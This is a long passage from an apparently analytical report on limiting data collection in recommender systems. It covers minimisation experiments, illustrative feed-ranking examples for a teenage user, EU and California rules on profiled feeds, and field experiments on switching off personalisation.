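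They tested this on two public collections of ratings. The main sample, from the film site MovieLens, had about 2,500 people, 170,000 ratings and 20,000 films, and everyone in it had rated at least 45 films. A second sample, with about 2,200 people rating places on Google, served as a check. The recommender had all the ratings from 70% of the users. For the remaining users, the researchers held back some ratings, gave the recommender only a few of the others and measured how well it predicted the held-back ones.

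The table gives the MovieLens results for the case where the researchers picked the ratings at random. The error is roughly the typical gap, in stars, between a predicted and an actual rating on a scale from 0.5 to 5, and large misses count more. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a user's ratings from those of similar users. Matrix factorisation describes each user and film with a short list of numbers learned from all the ratings.

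| Ratings shown per user | Share of the user's data withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

With 15 ratings per user, matrix factorisation's error was only 0.010 higher than with the full history, and its top ten recommendations were not significantly worse. The choice of ratings also mattered. With nearest neighbours, using the ratings of each user's 15 most widely rated films cut the error from 0.963 to 0.935.

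Two features of the test make small rating histories look more useful than they are. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 stars made up 61% of the total, so a guess near the middle is rarely far wrong. The recommender also had the complete ratings of most other users, which a service that minimised everyone's data would not have.

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) presents FIDO, a method for deciding when a service should stop collecting data. Prediction error usually passes through three phases as data accumulates. At first there is too little data for good predictions, then each addition helps steadily, and finally more data makes almost no difference. FIDO fits a separate curve to each phase during collection and stops collecting when the gain from more data drops below a threshold.

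In the larger of two GoogleLocal samples, with 1,500 users, FIDO stopped after collecting 42% of the available ratings at a medium threshold. An ideal rule, with access to all the results in advance, would have stopped at 41%, and the usual method of fitting a single curve would have continued to 61%. For 5,000 MovieLens users, FIDO stopped at 25%, and the ideal was 23%. The threshold mattered far more than the fitting method. The ideal stopping point for MovieLens ranged from 13% at the loosest threshold to 53% at the strictest, so whoever sets the threshold largely decides how much data is "necessary".

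In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) applied a stricter test than earlier research. They looked for the smallest history that kept each user's recommendations at a set percentage of their original quality, using two recommendation methods and three much larger datasets, from Netflix, MovieLens and the Million Song Dataset. To keep 98% of the original quality for each user, the more accurate method needed 49% of the stored history on Netflix and 67% on the song data. The simpler method needed between 16% and 49%. To keep 100%, the more accurate method needed about 98% or more of the history on every dataset.

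The last two percentage points of quality therefore required between a third and a half of the data. A company that insists on no loss of quality can justify keeping nearly everything, so allowing a small loss is the most important part of any minimisation rule.

The method of Leysen and colleagues requires the service to hold a user's full history, then re-run the recommender many times with different items removed to find the smallest sufficient history. On Netflix, the best procedure for the more accurate method needed about 6,300 runs on average. Leysen and colleagues' method could help a company delete unneeded data it already has, but it doesn't help much with new users, whose data the company should avoid collecting.

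### Why an average can hide large losses

In the experiment by Biega and colleagues, the average error rose only slightly, but some people's recommendations became much worse. This happens with the nearest-neighbour method because it relies on finding similar viewers. After a few ratings, it matches someone who likes popular films with a large group and uses the group's ratings to predict the rest. Someone who likes silent comedies and Korean horror has few close matches, so losing a single rating can change which viewers the software treats as similar. Keeping the most widely rated films did best on average, but it suits people with popular tastes better than people with unusual ones.

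A company can't easily pick out the affected users in advance. Biega and colleagues checked whether traits such as the number of ratings and the variety of genres predicted who would lose most. When the recommender had three ratings per user, these traits explained at most 10% of the variation in losses for nearest neighbours and 40% for matrix factorisation. Leysen and colleagues found large differences even among users with equally long histories. They suggested that niche or fast-changing tastes were the cause, but did not test that explanation directly.

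Shanmugam and colleagues found that measured accuracy fell for some users as the system collected more data, partly because the extra data did not represent their tastes and partly because the small tests for each user were noisy. They also tried software that chooses which ratings to request, and it took most of its data from a small group of users. A service that tailors its limits to individuals could therefore record a few children much more closely than the rest.

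### A worked storage limit

The following example is illustrative and uses invented figures. Suppose a service finds that its prediction error, in stars, after storing n interactions per user is:

E(n) = 0.80 + 0.40/√n

No amount of history removes the first 0.80. The second part shrinks as the history grows. Doubling the history from n to 2n reduces the error by:

0.40/√n − 0.40/√(2n) ≈ 0.117/√n

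This gain is less than 0.01 once √n exceeds 11.7, or once n passes about 137.

| Stored interactions | Error | Gain from doubling the history |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.857 | 0.017 |
| 137 | 0.834 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.818 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.804 | 0.001 |

If the service considers a gain of 0.01 too small for users to notice, it could store only the latest 140 or so interactions and delete the oldest as new ones arrive. The formula doesn't determine whether 0.01 is the right threshold. At 0.005, the limit would be about 549 interactions, about four times as many. The company should therefore record who chose the threshold and why, so that a regulator can challenge it.

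The limit also depends on whose error the service measures. Suppose one user in ten has unusual tastes, and error for these users follows 0.80 + 0.80/√n. The average error for all users is then 0.80 + 0.44/√n, and the same rule gives a limit of about 166 interactions. At that limit, doubling the history of users with unusual tastes would still reduce their error by 0.018. They would need about 549 interactions before the reduction from doubling fell to 0.01.

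Raising everyone's limit to 549 would more than triple the data stored about the other 90%, compared with the average rule, for very little benefit. It might be better to first ask users to state their preferences and check whether this reduces the gap. If it doesn't, the service could offer a longer history as a separate choice.

The formula cannot be calculated for a user with no stored history (n = 0), so a service has to measure that case separately. That case matters most for the default, because every child starts with no history.

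### Services that store 100,000 interactions

Large video companies have been moving towards much longer user histories. *SequenceO1* (2026) describes a system that uses up to 100,000 interactions per user on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. In a month-long test, the number of videos users finished rose by 2.33% on Douyin and 3.49% on Douyin Lite. Likes, comments and time spent also rose, and dislikes fell. The old system already combined 10,000 interactions with a separate module that searched each user's lifelong history, so at least part of the gain probably came from using the same data better.

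Kuaishou tested ECHO, which also handles histories of 100,000 interactions, for seven days on 5% of its traffic. Time in the app rose by 0.24%, and by 0.37% on Kuaishou Lite. The company already had advanced methods for using long histories, so these gains also reflect only what ECHO added. *LONGER* (2025) reports that in Douyin's shopping service, a model designed for longer histories raised orders per user from short videos by 4.6% and sales per user by 5.3%.

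These results are a good reason not to apply a limit of 137, or any figure from film ratings, directly to a video feed. The academic tests used small models and deliberate ratings, whereas a video app learns from thousands of brief reactions to a constantly changing supply of clips. A company would need to repeat the measurement with its own system and data.

However, the company tests measured engagement and sales. If a company's stated purpose is to increase viewing time, a gain of 0.24% could justify keeping almost any history. A company whose stated purpose is to recommend videos a 15-year-old will find interesting would need evidence that the older data makes its recommendations more interesting to them. Increasing viewing time is a poor justification for using children's data anyway, because the Children's Code lists strategies to extend engagement among the things that may harm children's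 wellbeing.

A shorter history also protects privacy less than its size suggests. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of minimising data and found that the privacy people get from it does not match what they expect. A few unusual items can be enough to identify someone. Biega and colleagues found that profiles made from a user's favourite or least favourite films were easier to identify than those made from widely rated films. A storage limit reduces what a leak can expose, but the service still has to treat the remaining history as personal data and secure it.

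### Training the shared model on minors' data

The studies by Biega et al. and Leysen et al. mainly limit the data a recommender uses to serve one person, not the data that trains the shared model. Leysen et al. treat training as a separate problem that will probably need its own rules, and their results don't show how much training data a model needs.

A service that wants to train on children's behaviour must justify that as a separate purpose. The Children's Code's objections to bundling and catch-all purposes apply here too. Biega and colleagues, who included a legal scholar, consider "improving user experience" generally too vague a purpose under the GDPR. European regulators have also examined service improvement separately from advertising. In the EDPB's 2022 rulings on three Meta services, the Facebook and Instagram cases concerned advertising, while the WhatsApp case concerned service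 improvement.

The recommender in the MovieLens experiment predicted a new user's ratings from a small amount of that person's data and the full ratings of other people. A child can therefore have a personalised feed without contributing a complete viewing history to the shared model. This weakens an argument a company could make, that recommendations require a trained model and so a child who asks for them has also asked for the training.

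The experiment does not show that a company could leave every child out of its training data. Biega and colleagues divided users at random, so those who supplied full ratings resembled those whose ratings the system predicted. A model trained only on adults might serve teenagers badly or push them towards adult tastes. The GDPR also requires data to be adequate for its purpose, which can mean collecting more data about an under-represented group.

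A company could reasonably leave children's behaviour out of training by default and offer a separate setting for those who want to contribute. It could then compare the model's predictions for teenagers when trained with and without the volunteers' data. Volunteers may differ from other teenagers, so the comparison would only roughly indicate how much the excluded data would improve predictions.

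A service can erase a child's viewing history and any list of numbers the model has learned about that child, but this does not reverse the changes the history made to the part of the model shared across users. The service can retrain without the data, and many recommenders are retrained often, but a model that continues training from its previous version may keep some of the history's influence.

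The same difficulty arises when a service discovers that a supposed adult is 14, because it may already have trained on months of the child's behaviour. Its training records therefore need to show which account each example came from, at least until it has finished checking the user's age. The inventory should list that link as personal data, with its own purpose and deletion date.

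## Building a feed that works with profiling switched off

A service that has stopped using watch time and inferred interests still needs something to show when a teenager opens the app. It can show the newest posts from followed accounts, the most popular posts overall, or a list that its staff pick. It can also show posts similar to the one on screen, base its choices only on what the teenager does in the current visit, or use topics the teenager has chosen.

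### Six posts in eight orders

The example uses the video app from earlier sections and its 15-year-old user in London, who follows a museum and a skateboard shop. All figures are invented. The last column comes from the app's personalised model, which needs the teenager's viewing history.

| Post | Topic | Followed account | Age | Views | Predicted watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Museum's film about a fossil | Science | Yes | 5 hours | 8,000 | 9 seconds |
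| B. Skateboard shop's new trick | Skateboarding | Yes | 1 hour | 40 | 18 seconds |
| C. "What I eat in a day" | Food | No | 6 hours | 240,000 | 48 seconds |
| D. Argument about football | Football | No | 30 hours | 900,000 | 14 seconds |
| E. Guitar lesson | Music | No | 72 hours | 300,000 | 22 seconds |
| F. How to build a skate ramp | Skateboarding | No | 12 hours | 60,000 | 31 seconds |

The teenager has recently lingered on videos about diets, so the personalised feed opens with C. The other methods ignore the predicted watch times.

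| Method | Setting in the example | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | Longest predicted watch time first | C, F, E, B, D, A |
| Newest first | Followed accounts only | B, A |
| Popularity, total | Most views first | D, E, C, F, A, B |
| Popularity, hourly | Most views per hour first | C, D, F, E, A, B |
| Human selection | Staff picked three and ordered them | E, A, F |
| Item on screen | F is playing | B, E, D, A, C |
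| Current session | The teenager finished E and skipped D | A, F, B, C |
| Chosen topics | Skateboarding and music, newest first | B, F, E |

### Newest first from followed accounts

This method shows only posts from followed accounts, sorted by age, so the feed ends after posts B and A. Users can reach the end, which is rare in a short-video app.

A new user who follows nobody sees an empty screen, so the app has to suggest accounts. The tool that suggests them is also a recommender, and if it matches a teenager's phone contacts or guesses interests from the device, the service is profiling again. A starter list of accounts that staff have grouped by subject avoids this.

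The easiest way to game the feed is to post often. If the skateboard shop posted every ten minutes, it would put about 30 videos above the museum's five-hour-old film. Creators can also delete and repost a video so that it counts as new, or run giveaways that require a follow. A limit on consecutive posts from one account deals with frequent posting and needs no data about the viewer.

### Overall popularity

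A popularity feed treats a new user like everyone else, so it is the simplest option for someone who follows nobody. The app can count how often a video plays without recording who watched it. Detecting fake views is harder, because the app has to recognise a device that plays the same video hundreds of times. A short-lived identifier that the company uses only to catch fraud would be enough.

The ranking depends heavily on how the app counts views. By total views, the three-day-old guitar lesson comes second and the diet video third. Counting views per hour gives newer videos a better chance and moves the diet video to first place, where the personalised feed had also put it. Hourly counts are also easier to manipulate. The skateboard shop would need about 40,000 fake views within the hour to take B to the top of the hourly list, compared with about 900,000 for the list of total views.

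Popular videos also gain views from being on the list, so early leaders tend to stay on it. Views reflect what held other people's attention, so this feed still optimizes largely for engagement even though it uses no data about the viewer. A service could instead rank videos by how many viewers said they would recommend them to a friend, although it would have far less data.

### Human selection

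Staff at the app pick a guitar lesson, a museum's film and a ramp guide for the week, and a new user gets the complete list on the first day. Bots can't influence these choices, so anyone who wants to game the list has to persuade, befriend or pay a member of staff. The company's commercial partners may find that easier than outsiders do.

The main limit of editorial selection is scale. Staff can watch only a tiny fraction of the billions of videos uploaded each year, so they will mostly choose from what is already popular or what someone has brought to their attention. A teenager interested in medieval weaving may find nothing on it. Separate lists by language or subject help, if the teenager chooses which to open.

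### The item on screen and the current session

While F is playing, software can compare its words, sounds and images with those of the other videos. If their similarity to F, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for B, 0.5 for E, 0.3 for D, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for C, the app shows them in that order. This ranking requires no information about the viewer except which video is playing, which the app must already have. A new user's first video can come from a search or the popular list.

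Some services instead treat videos as similar if the same people watched them. This relies on other users' viewing records, and someone can manipulate it by having fake accounts play two videos one after the other. If a service compares the videos themselves, uploaders can use the cruder trick of copying a popular video's title, tags or soundtrack to appear next to it.

This method can also narrow a feed without any stored profile. If the teenager opens one diet video, the next most similar video is probably about diets too, and so is the one after it. The app can interrupt the sequence by inserting a video from the popular list after every two or three similar ones.

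A session feed uses everything the teenager has done since opening the app. In the example, the teenager finished the guitar lesson and skipped the football argument. A simple version scores each remaining video by its similarity to the guitar lesson minus its similarity to the football argument.

| Post | Similarity to E, finished | Similarity to D, skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
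| F | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The session feed ranks the museum's film first, although the personalised model ranked it last. A new user's first two or three videos have to come from another method, but after that the session feed works as well as it does for anyone else. Creators can game it with clips designed to hold people for the first few seconds, since a single long view counts for a lot when the app has only a handful of reactions to use.

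The app also has to decide when a session ends. If a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, the app deletes the reactions and starts again. If it lasts as long as the user stays logged in, which on a phone can be years, the app ends up rebuilding the viewing history.

### Chosen topics

A teenager can pick skateboarding and music from a list at sign-up, and the app then shows matching posts, newest first. The app needs another way to choose posts for users who skip this step.

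Uploaders can use false labels to get their videos into more feeds. If the creator of the football argument tagged it "music", it would appear between the ramp guide and the guitar lesson. The app can check labels with software that classifies videos, which is not profiling because the software evaluates the video and not the viewer. Users' choices also go out of date, so the app should ask again from time to time. The list of choices can be sensitive. If a 15-year-old picks "anxiety" or "coming out", the company should keep that from advertisers and other users.

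### Which rules allow each method

The table gives readings of the legal texts, not rulings. The SB 976 column assumes that no parent has consented to a personalised feed.

| Method | Data about the viewer | Children's Code, with profiling off | California's SB 976 | Non-profiled option under Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Follow list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Popularity | None, or country and language | Allowed | Allowed if the app does not store the country | Allowed |
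| Human selection | None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Item on screen | The video now playing | Allowed | Probably allowed if the app then discards the information | Probably allowed |
| Current session | Watch time and skips in this visit | Probably not allowed | Doubtful | Probably not allowed |
| Chosen topics | Topic list | Allowed | Uncertain | Allowed |

The session feed is the hardest case because it can involve profiling even though the app stores no lasting record. The GDPR's definition of profiling sets no minimum storage time, so it covers guessing from a skipped video that a teenager dislikes football, although an engineer might reasonably call the feed non-profiled. Under SB 976, the app would also have to argue that videos from ten minutes ago are not part of the user's history on the platform.

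California's exemption for express requests may not cover topics that users choose, because it refers to particular items and creators. The app could instead ask for a topic at each visit, treat the answer as a search and then discard it.

For the London teenager, the app could show posts from followed accounts first, then other posts on chosen topics, then the rest by total views. The order would be B, A, F, E, D, C. A teenager who has just joined and chosen nothing would see posts ranked by total views, starting with the football argument.

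### Meta's Non-Personalized Feed and the EU alternatives

The consent judgment between Meta and the US states uses the first method. According to PPC Land, it defines a Non-Personalized Feed as one that shows posts from accounts the teenager follows or has friended, in chronological order. Meta can still remove or limit posts when reasonably necessary for security, platform integrity or legal compliance, and the agreement does not count this as personalisation. Meta must offer the feed within four months of the judgment's effective date, so by late December 2026. Teenagers have to opt in, but Meta must prompt them about the choice, and a supervising parent can make it for them.

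In the example, this feed would show B, then A, and nothing else. The definition excludes popular posts, staff picks and topics, so a teenager who follows nobody would see an empty page, which could discourage people from choosing the feed. But a narrow definition makes the feed easy to check, because an auditor only has to compare the posts with the follow list and the posting times.

The option applies to the teenager's "default home feed". Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers more, requiring an alternative that doesn't use profiling for each recommender system on a very large platform. When the duty began to apply in August 2023, Meta announced that people in the EU could choose to see Reels and Stories only from accounts they follow, newest first, and to get search results based only on the words they type.

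With personalisation off, TikTok's For You feed instead shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, according to the company's announcement that August, while the feed of followed accounts runs in chronological order. The two companies' methods differ because most Facebook and Instagram users have built up a list of friends and followed accounts, whereas many people open TikTok to watch strangers. TikTok's version would show the six posts in roughly the popular order, with the football argument or the diet video first, while Meta's would show neither of those two.

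YouTube takes a third approach when users don't want a history. Since August 2023, people who turn off their watch history and have little earlier history have seen a nearly empty home page with a search bar. This protects privacy well but offers very little to people who came to browse.

### Keeping the data and changing the objective

The rival approach keeps the profile but changes what the recommender optimizes for. For example, the app could occasionally ask users whether a video was worth their time and train a model to predict their answers for other videos. The model would still use the teenager's history, including watch time, to make these predictions.

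| Post | Predicted watch time | Predicted chance the teenager would call it worth the time |
|---|---|---|
| F. Skate ramp | 31 seconds | 0.70 |
| B. Skateboard trick | 18 seconds | 0.62 |
| E. Guitar lesson | 22 seconds | 0.58 |
| A. Fossil film | 9 seconds | 0.55 |
| D. Football argument | 14 seconds | 0.25 |
| C. "What I eat in a day" | 48 seconds | 0.15 |

The diet video falls from first place to last. The company holds as much data about the teenager as before, and slightly more once it stores the survey answers.

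In 2026 the European Commission began pressing platforms in this direction under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. Its findings so far are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

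The first finding, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constant new content can put users into "autopilot mode", and TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, but asked only that it adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

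The second finding, against Meta on 10 July, is slightly more specific. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It also criticises Meta's existing safeguards, because users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, and parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. The Commission is still investigating separately whether Instagram and Facebook draw minors into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos.

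These two findings also matter for non-profiled feeds. A list of popular videos that scrolls endlessly and plays automatically doesn't use a profile, but it keeps most of the features the Commission objected to, while the feed of followed accounts does better because it ends.

### The finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes"

In preliminary findings on 6 November, the European Commission objected to the way TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly, according to the Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*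 (2026).

Officials said the EU's accusation against TikTok was the first time its regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. Removing individual videos would therefore not solve the problem.

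The Commission also found that TikTok's existing tools do little. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while, partly because viewing time counts for more than the request. Suppose the teenager in the example presses "not interested" on a diet video, and the app cuts the scores of similar videos by 30%. The score for diet video C falls from 48 to 33.6, which is still above the ramp guide's 31, so C stays at the top. If the app treated the request as an instruction, C would disappear.

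TikTok's main measure is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's description of it in the company's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok rated the risk in the wider category of "online engagement" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It did not state how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so, as Isola points out, removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, people receive runs of recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive.

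TikTok rejected the November findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The company said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. Outsiders cannot yet judge this dispute well because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts, and obtained internal company documents. TikTok can examine the case file, but independent researchers cannot repeat the tests.

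Independent evidence points the same way. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies that found TikTok's For You feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos into depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer wants binding rules for the whole industry and regards adjusting individual feeds as tinkering.

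### Whether removing watch time would be enough

A company can still maximise engagement after turning off one signal. If TikTok dropped viewing time but kept likes, comments and shares, its model could learn from those which videos provoke the strongest reactions. The Commission's description of the problem includes liking as well as watching.

Many people also watch without ever tapping anything, so viewing time is nearly the only information a short-video app has about them. Without it, their feed would fall back on popular videos or topics they have chosen. That may be acceptable, but the Commission's request would in practice move a large group of users towards a non-profiled feed.

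Explicit preferences don't always protect people either. Someone with an eating disorder may deliberately follow weight-loss accounts, and a recommender that gives more weight to stated preferences would show that person more weight-loss videos. The newest-first feed has the same problem. Both need a separate limit on repeated videos about subjects such as dieting, which the service can apply to everyone's feed without knowing who is watching.

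Accounts of the proposed EU KIDS Act differ on how far it would go. Commission officials told journalists that it would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and that the TikTok case had inspired the provision. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a requirement for recommenders to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. An earlier report described a complete ban on profiled feeds. Under the officials' version, a company could combine viewing time with topics the child has chosen and still put the diet video first. Under Rijo's version, it could not use viewing time but might still build a profile from likes and follows. A full ban would leave only non-profiled methods.

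### "Better Feeds" and long-term value

*Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers written by recommender-system specialists for Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, sets out a fuller version of the rival approach. It treats chronological feeds and limits on personalisation as incomplete answers, partly because a newest-first feed rewards accounts that post constantly. It recommends that platforms optimise for long-term user value, meaning what people want on reflection rather than what holds their attention in the moment.

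The first recommendation is that platforms disclose the data their recommenders use, the weight they give each signal and how they measure success. The second is that they let users choose between recommenders, including at least one designed for long-term value, which would be the default for minors. The third is that they run long experiments, called holdouts, in which a small group of users keeps the old design while everyone else gets the changes, and publish the overall results.

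The holdout is needed because short tests favour changes that increase engagement. Suppose a change adds two minutes of viewing a day in its first week, but after nine months more of the people who received it have deleted the app or say they regret the time they spend on it. A company that tested the change for only a week would approve it, and would see the harm only if it had kept a group of users without the change to compare against over the nine months.

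Holdouts raise an ethical problem when the change being tested is a safeguard. Martin describes Bloomberg's reporting on an internal TikTok review of the case of Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. Nasca had watched one video after another about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The changes might not have saved him, but the case shows that a company should not test protections for children by withholding them from some children over a long period. It could instead give everyone the safeguard and compare results before and after, and use holdouts only for new features meant to increase use.

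Long-term value also has a weakness as a legal standard because the company chooses how to measure it. Surveys cover only the people who answer them. Counting users who are still active after a year is easier, but compulsive use would raise that number too. The guide's call to disclose success measures helps because a regulator could at least see that a company had chosen a flattering one.

### What each approach fixes

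Switching off profiling has advantages that changing the ranking objective does not. It prevents a viewing record from building up, so the company knows less about each user and has less to leak, reuse for advertising or hand over to someone else. It also stops the app from detecting that a particular teenager lingers on diet videos and recommending more of them. An auditor can check much of this by tracing which data reach the ranking software, without having to decide what counts as a good video.

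A new objective, on the other hand, changes what gets promoted to everyone. If the diet video is the most popular clip of the hour, a popularity feed shows it to every teenager who has profiling off, including those it could harm. A recommender that predicts which videos people will consider worthwhile could rank it low for all of them. That recommender would also serve the teenager who likes medieval weaving, whose interest the popular list and the staff picks are likely to miss.

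*Better Feeds* would start minors on a recommender designed for long-term value. If that recommender uses a behavioural profile, it would breach the Children's Code rule that profiling must be off by default, however good its objective. A company could argue that better recommendations are a compelling reason to have profiling on by default, in the child's best interests. It would need strong evidence, since the ICO's examples of compelling reasons are much narrower.

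The company can resolve the conflict by using one approach when profiling is off and the other when it is on. In London, ranking by watch time would make it hard to meet the Code's duty to protect children who have turned profiling on. The 15-year-old would see the skateboard trick, the fossil film and the ramp guide first with profiling off, and the ramp guide, the trick and the guitar lesson first with it on. The diet video would come last in both feeds.

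## What changes when personalisation is switched off

Companies that oppose protective defaults have warned of five costs: less relevant feeds, more harmful or unwanted content, less exposure for small creators and sellers, users leaving for rival services, and lost revenue. Researchers have tested some of these claims on live services by changing the feed for randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who kept the usual one. The three main experiments were:

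| Service | Users | Length | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, a Chinese shopping platform | 555,800 customers, about half in each group | One ordinary day in summer 2019 | The home page recommended products without using personal data |
| Facebook and Instagram | US users who agreed to take part and answered surveys | 24 September to 23 December 2020 | The newest posts came first, in place of the ranked feed |
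| X | 4,965 US users | About seven weeks in summer 2023 | Each user had either the ranked feed or a newest-first feed of followed accounts |

All three experiments tested older systems. Even the X results, published in 2026, predate X's rewrite of its recommender. Personalisation may contribute more now that some video apps draw on 100,000 past interactions per user.

### Relevance, and what people do without it

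In the litigation over California's SB 976, YouTube's vice-president of engineering said that its system predicts what will be "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable" to each user, according to the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Calvert argues that if the companies' predictions are accurate, the law stops minors from efficiently finding lawful content they want.

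The Alibaba experiment is the most direct test of how much relevance depends on personal data. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Tianshu Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes how the home page chose recommendations for one group of customers using their demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other group it used only product and merchant data, so it recommended whatever was popular at the time. CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun is a professor, reports that customers without personalisation viewed 33.6% fewer recommended products and were 75.3% less likely to click on the ones they saw. The value of sales from the home page recommendations fell by 81.1%.

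These figures leave out the search bar, which worked as before for both groups. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the same customers' searches in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* and found that they partly made up for the worse recommendations by searching more.

| Average per customer | Change in home page recommendations | Change in search | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
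| Products viewed | −39.0 | +8.5 | 22% |
| Clicks | −4.4 | +0.3 | 7% |
| Value of sales, in the study's units | −1.11 | +0.58 | 53% |

Search sales rose by 6.4%, which implies that they were originally worth about 9.1 per customer, compared with 1.36 from the home page. Combined sales from the two fell by about 5%. That is still a serious loss for a shopping company, but the 81% figure covers only one part of the site.

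Customers' searches also show what they missed. The home page showed 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and customers searched for 9% more of them. People who lost recommendations matching their past interests typed longer, more specific queries, as if they already had an item in mind. Grocery and furniture products appeared about four times as often, and customers searched for 20% more of them, using more general words. The list of popular products therefore gave some people ideas that their personalised recommendations had not.

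Alibaba tested a crude alternative to personalisation. A better home page without profiling could have asked customers which categories they liked or suggested products similar to the one on screen. Yuan and colleagues point out that ordinary tests of recommenders adjust an algorithm slightly and so produce much smaller differences. The Alibaba result is closer to an upper limit on the loss than to a forecast for a carefully designed feed.

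Search may also be a weaker substitute on a video app, because a teenager who opens one out of boredom may have nothing to type, unlike a shopper who wants a winter coat. The recovery in sales came from people who could say what they wanted. Clicks, which depend more on casual browsing, recovered by only 7%.

### Time spent, and whether users are better off

The 2020 experiment replaced some participants' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The academics who ran it worked with Meta staff but had the final say over the findings. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user in the US, and those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more. Both groups were heavy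 users, so the fair comparison is between them. The newest-first group spent about 21% less time than the ranked-feed group.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. At the time, X users could choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a newest-first feed. The researchers paid participants to stay on the feed they were randomly assigned, and about 85% said they had mostly or always done so.

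The results depended on which feed people started with. Among users who had been on the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a seventh of the typical spread between users. Among those already on the ranked feed, switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, a drop that could have been due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on participants' wellbeing, but the measure covered general life satisfaction, so it could have missed shorter-term effects, such as a feed making someone's evening better or worse.

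When users spend less time on the feed, the company loses advertising revenue. Users may be better or worse off, depending on whether that time was worth spending. The following example uses invented figures for two teenagers.

| | Minutes a day, personalised | Of which worthwhile | Minutes a day, non-profiled | Of which worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager who scrolls out of habit | 60 | 25 | 40 | 24 |
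| Teenager who uses the app to learn guitar | 60 | 55 | 40 | 30 |

The company loses 20 minutes a day from each teenager, so engagement data would record the same loss for both. But the first gives up one worthwhile minute and gets 20 minutes back for something else, while the second loses 25 worthwhile minutes.

A service could tell these cases apart by asking a random sample of users, at the end of a session, how much of that time had been worth it, and comparing the answers across the two feeds. The question should cover the whole session, because someone may enjoy each of 80 clips and still regret the hour. The service could also let people use each feed for several weeks and then make them pick one, with neither preselected. Neither measure is perfect, and people who regret their scrolling may still choose the feed that encourages it. A large gap between the survey answers and the choices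 would suggest a problem of self-control.

YouTube told the California court that it optimises its system for "long-term user satisfaction". If so, it already measures satisfaction and could publish the results for users with and without personalised recommendations. Those results would be better evidence for its claim than watch time.

### Harmful and unwanted content

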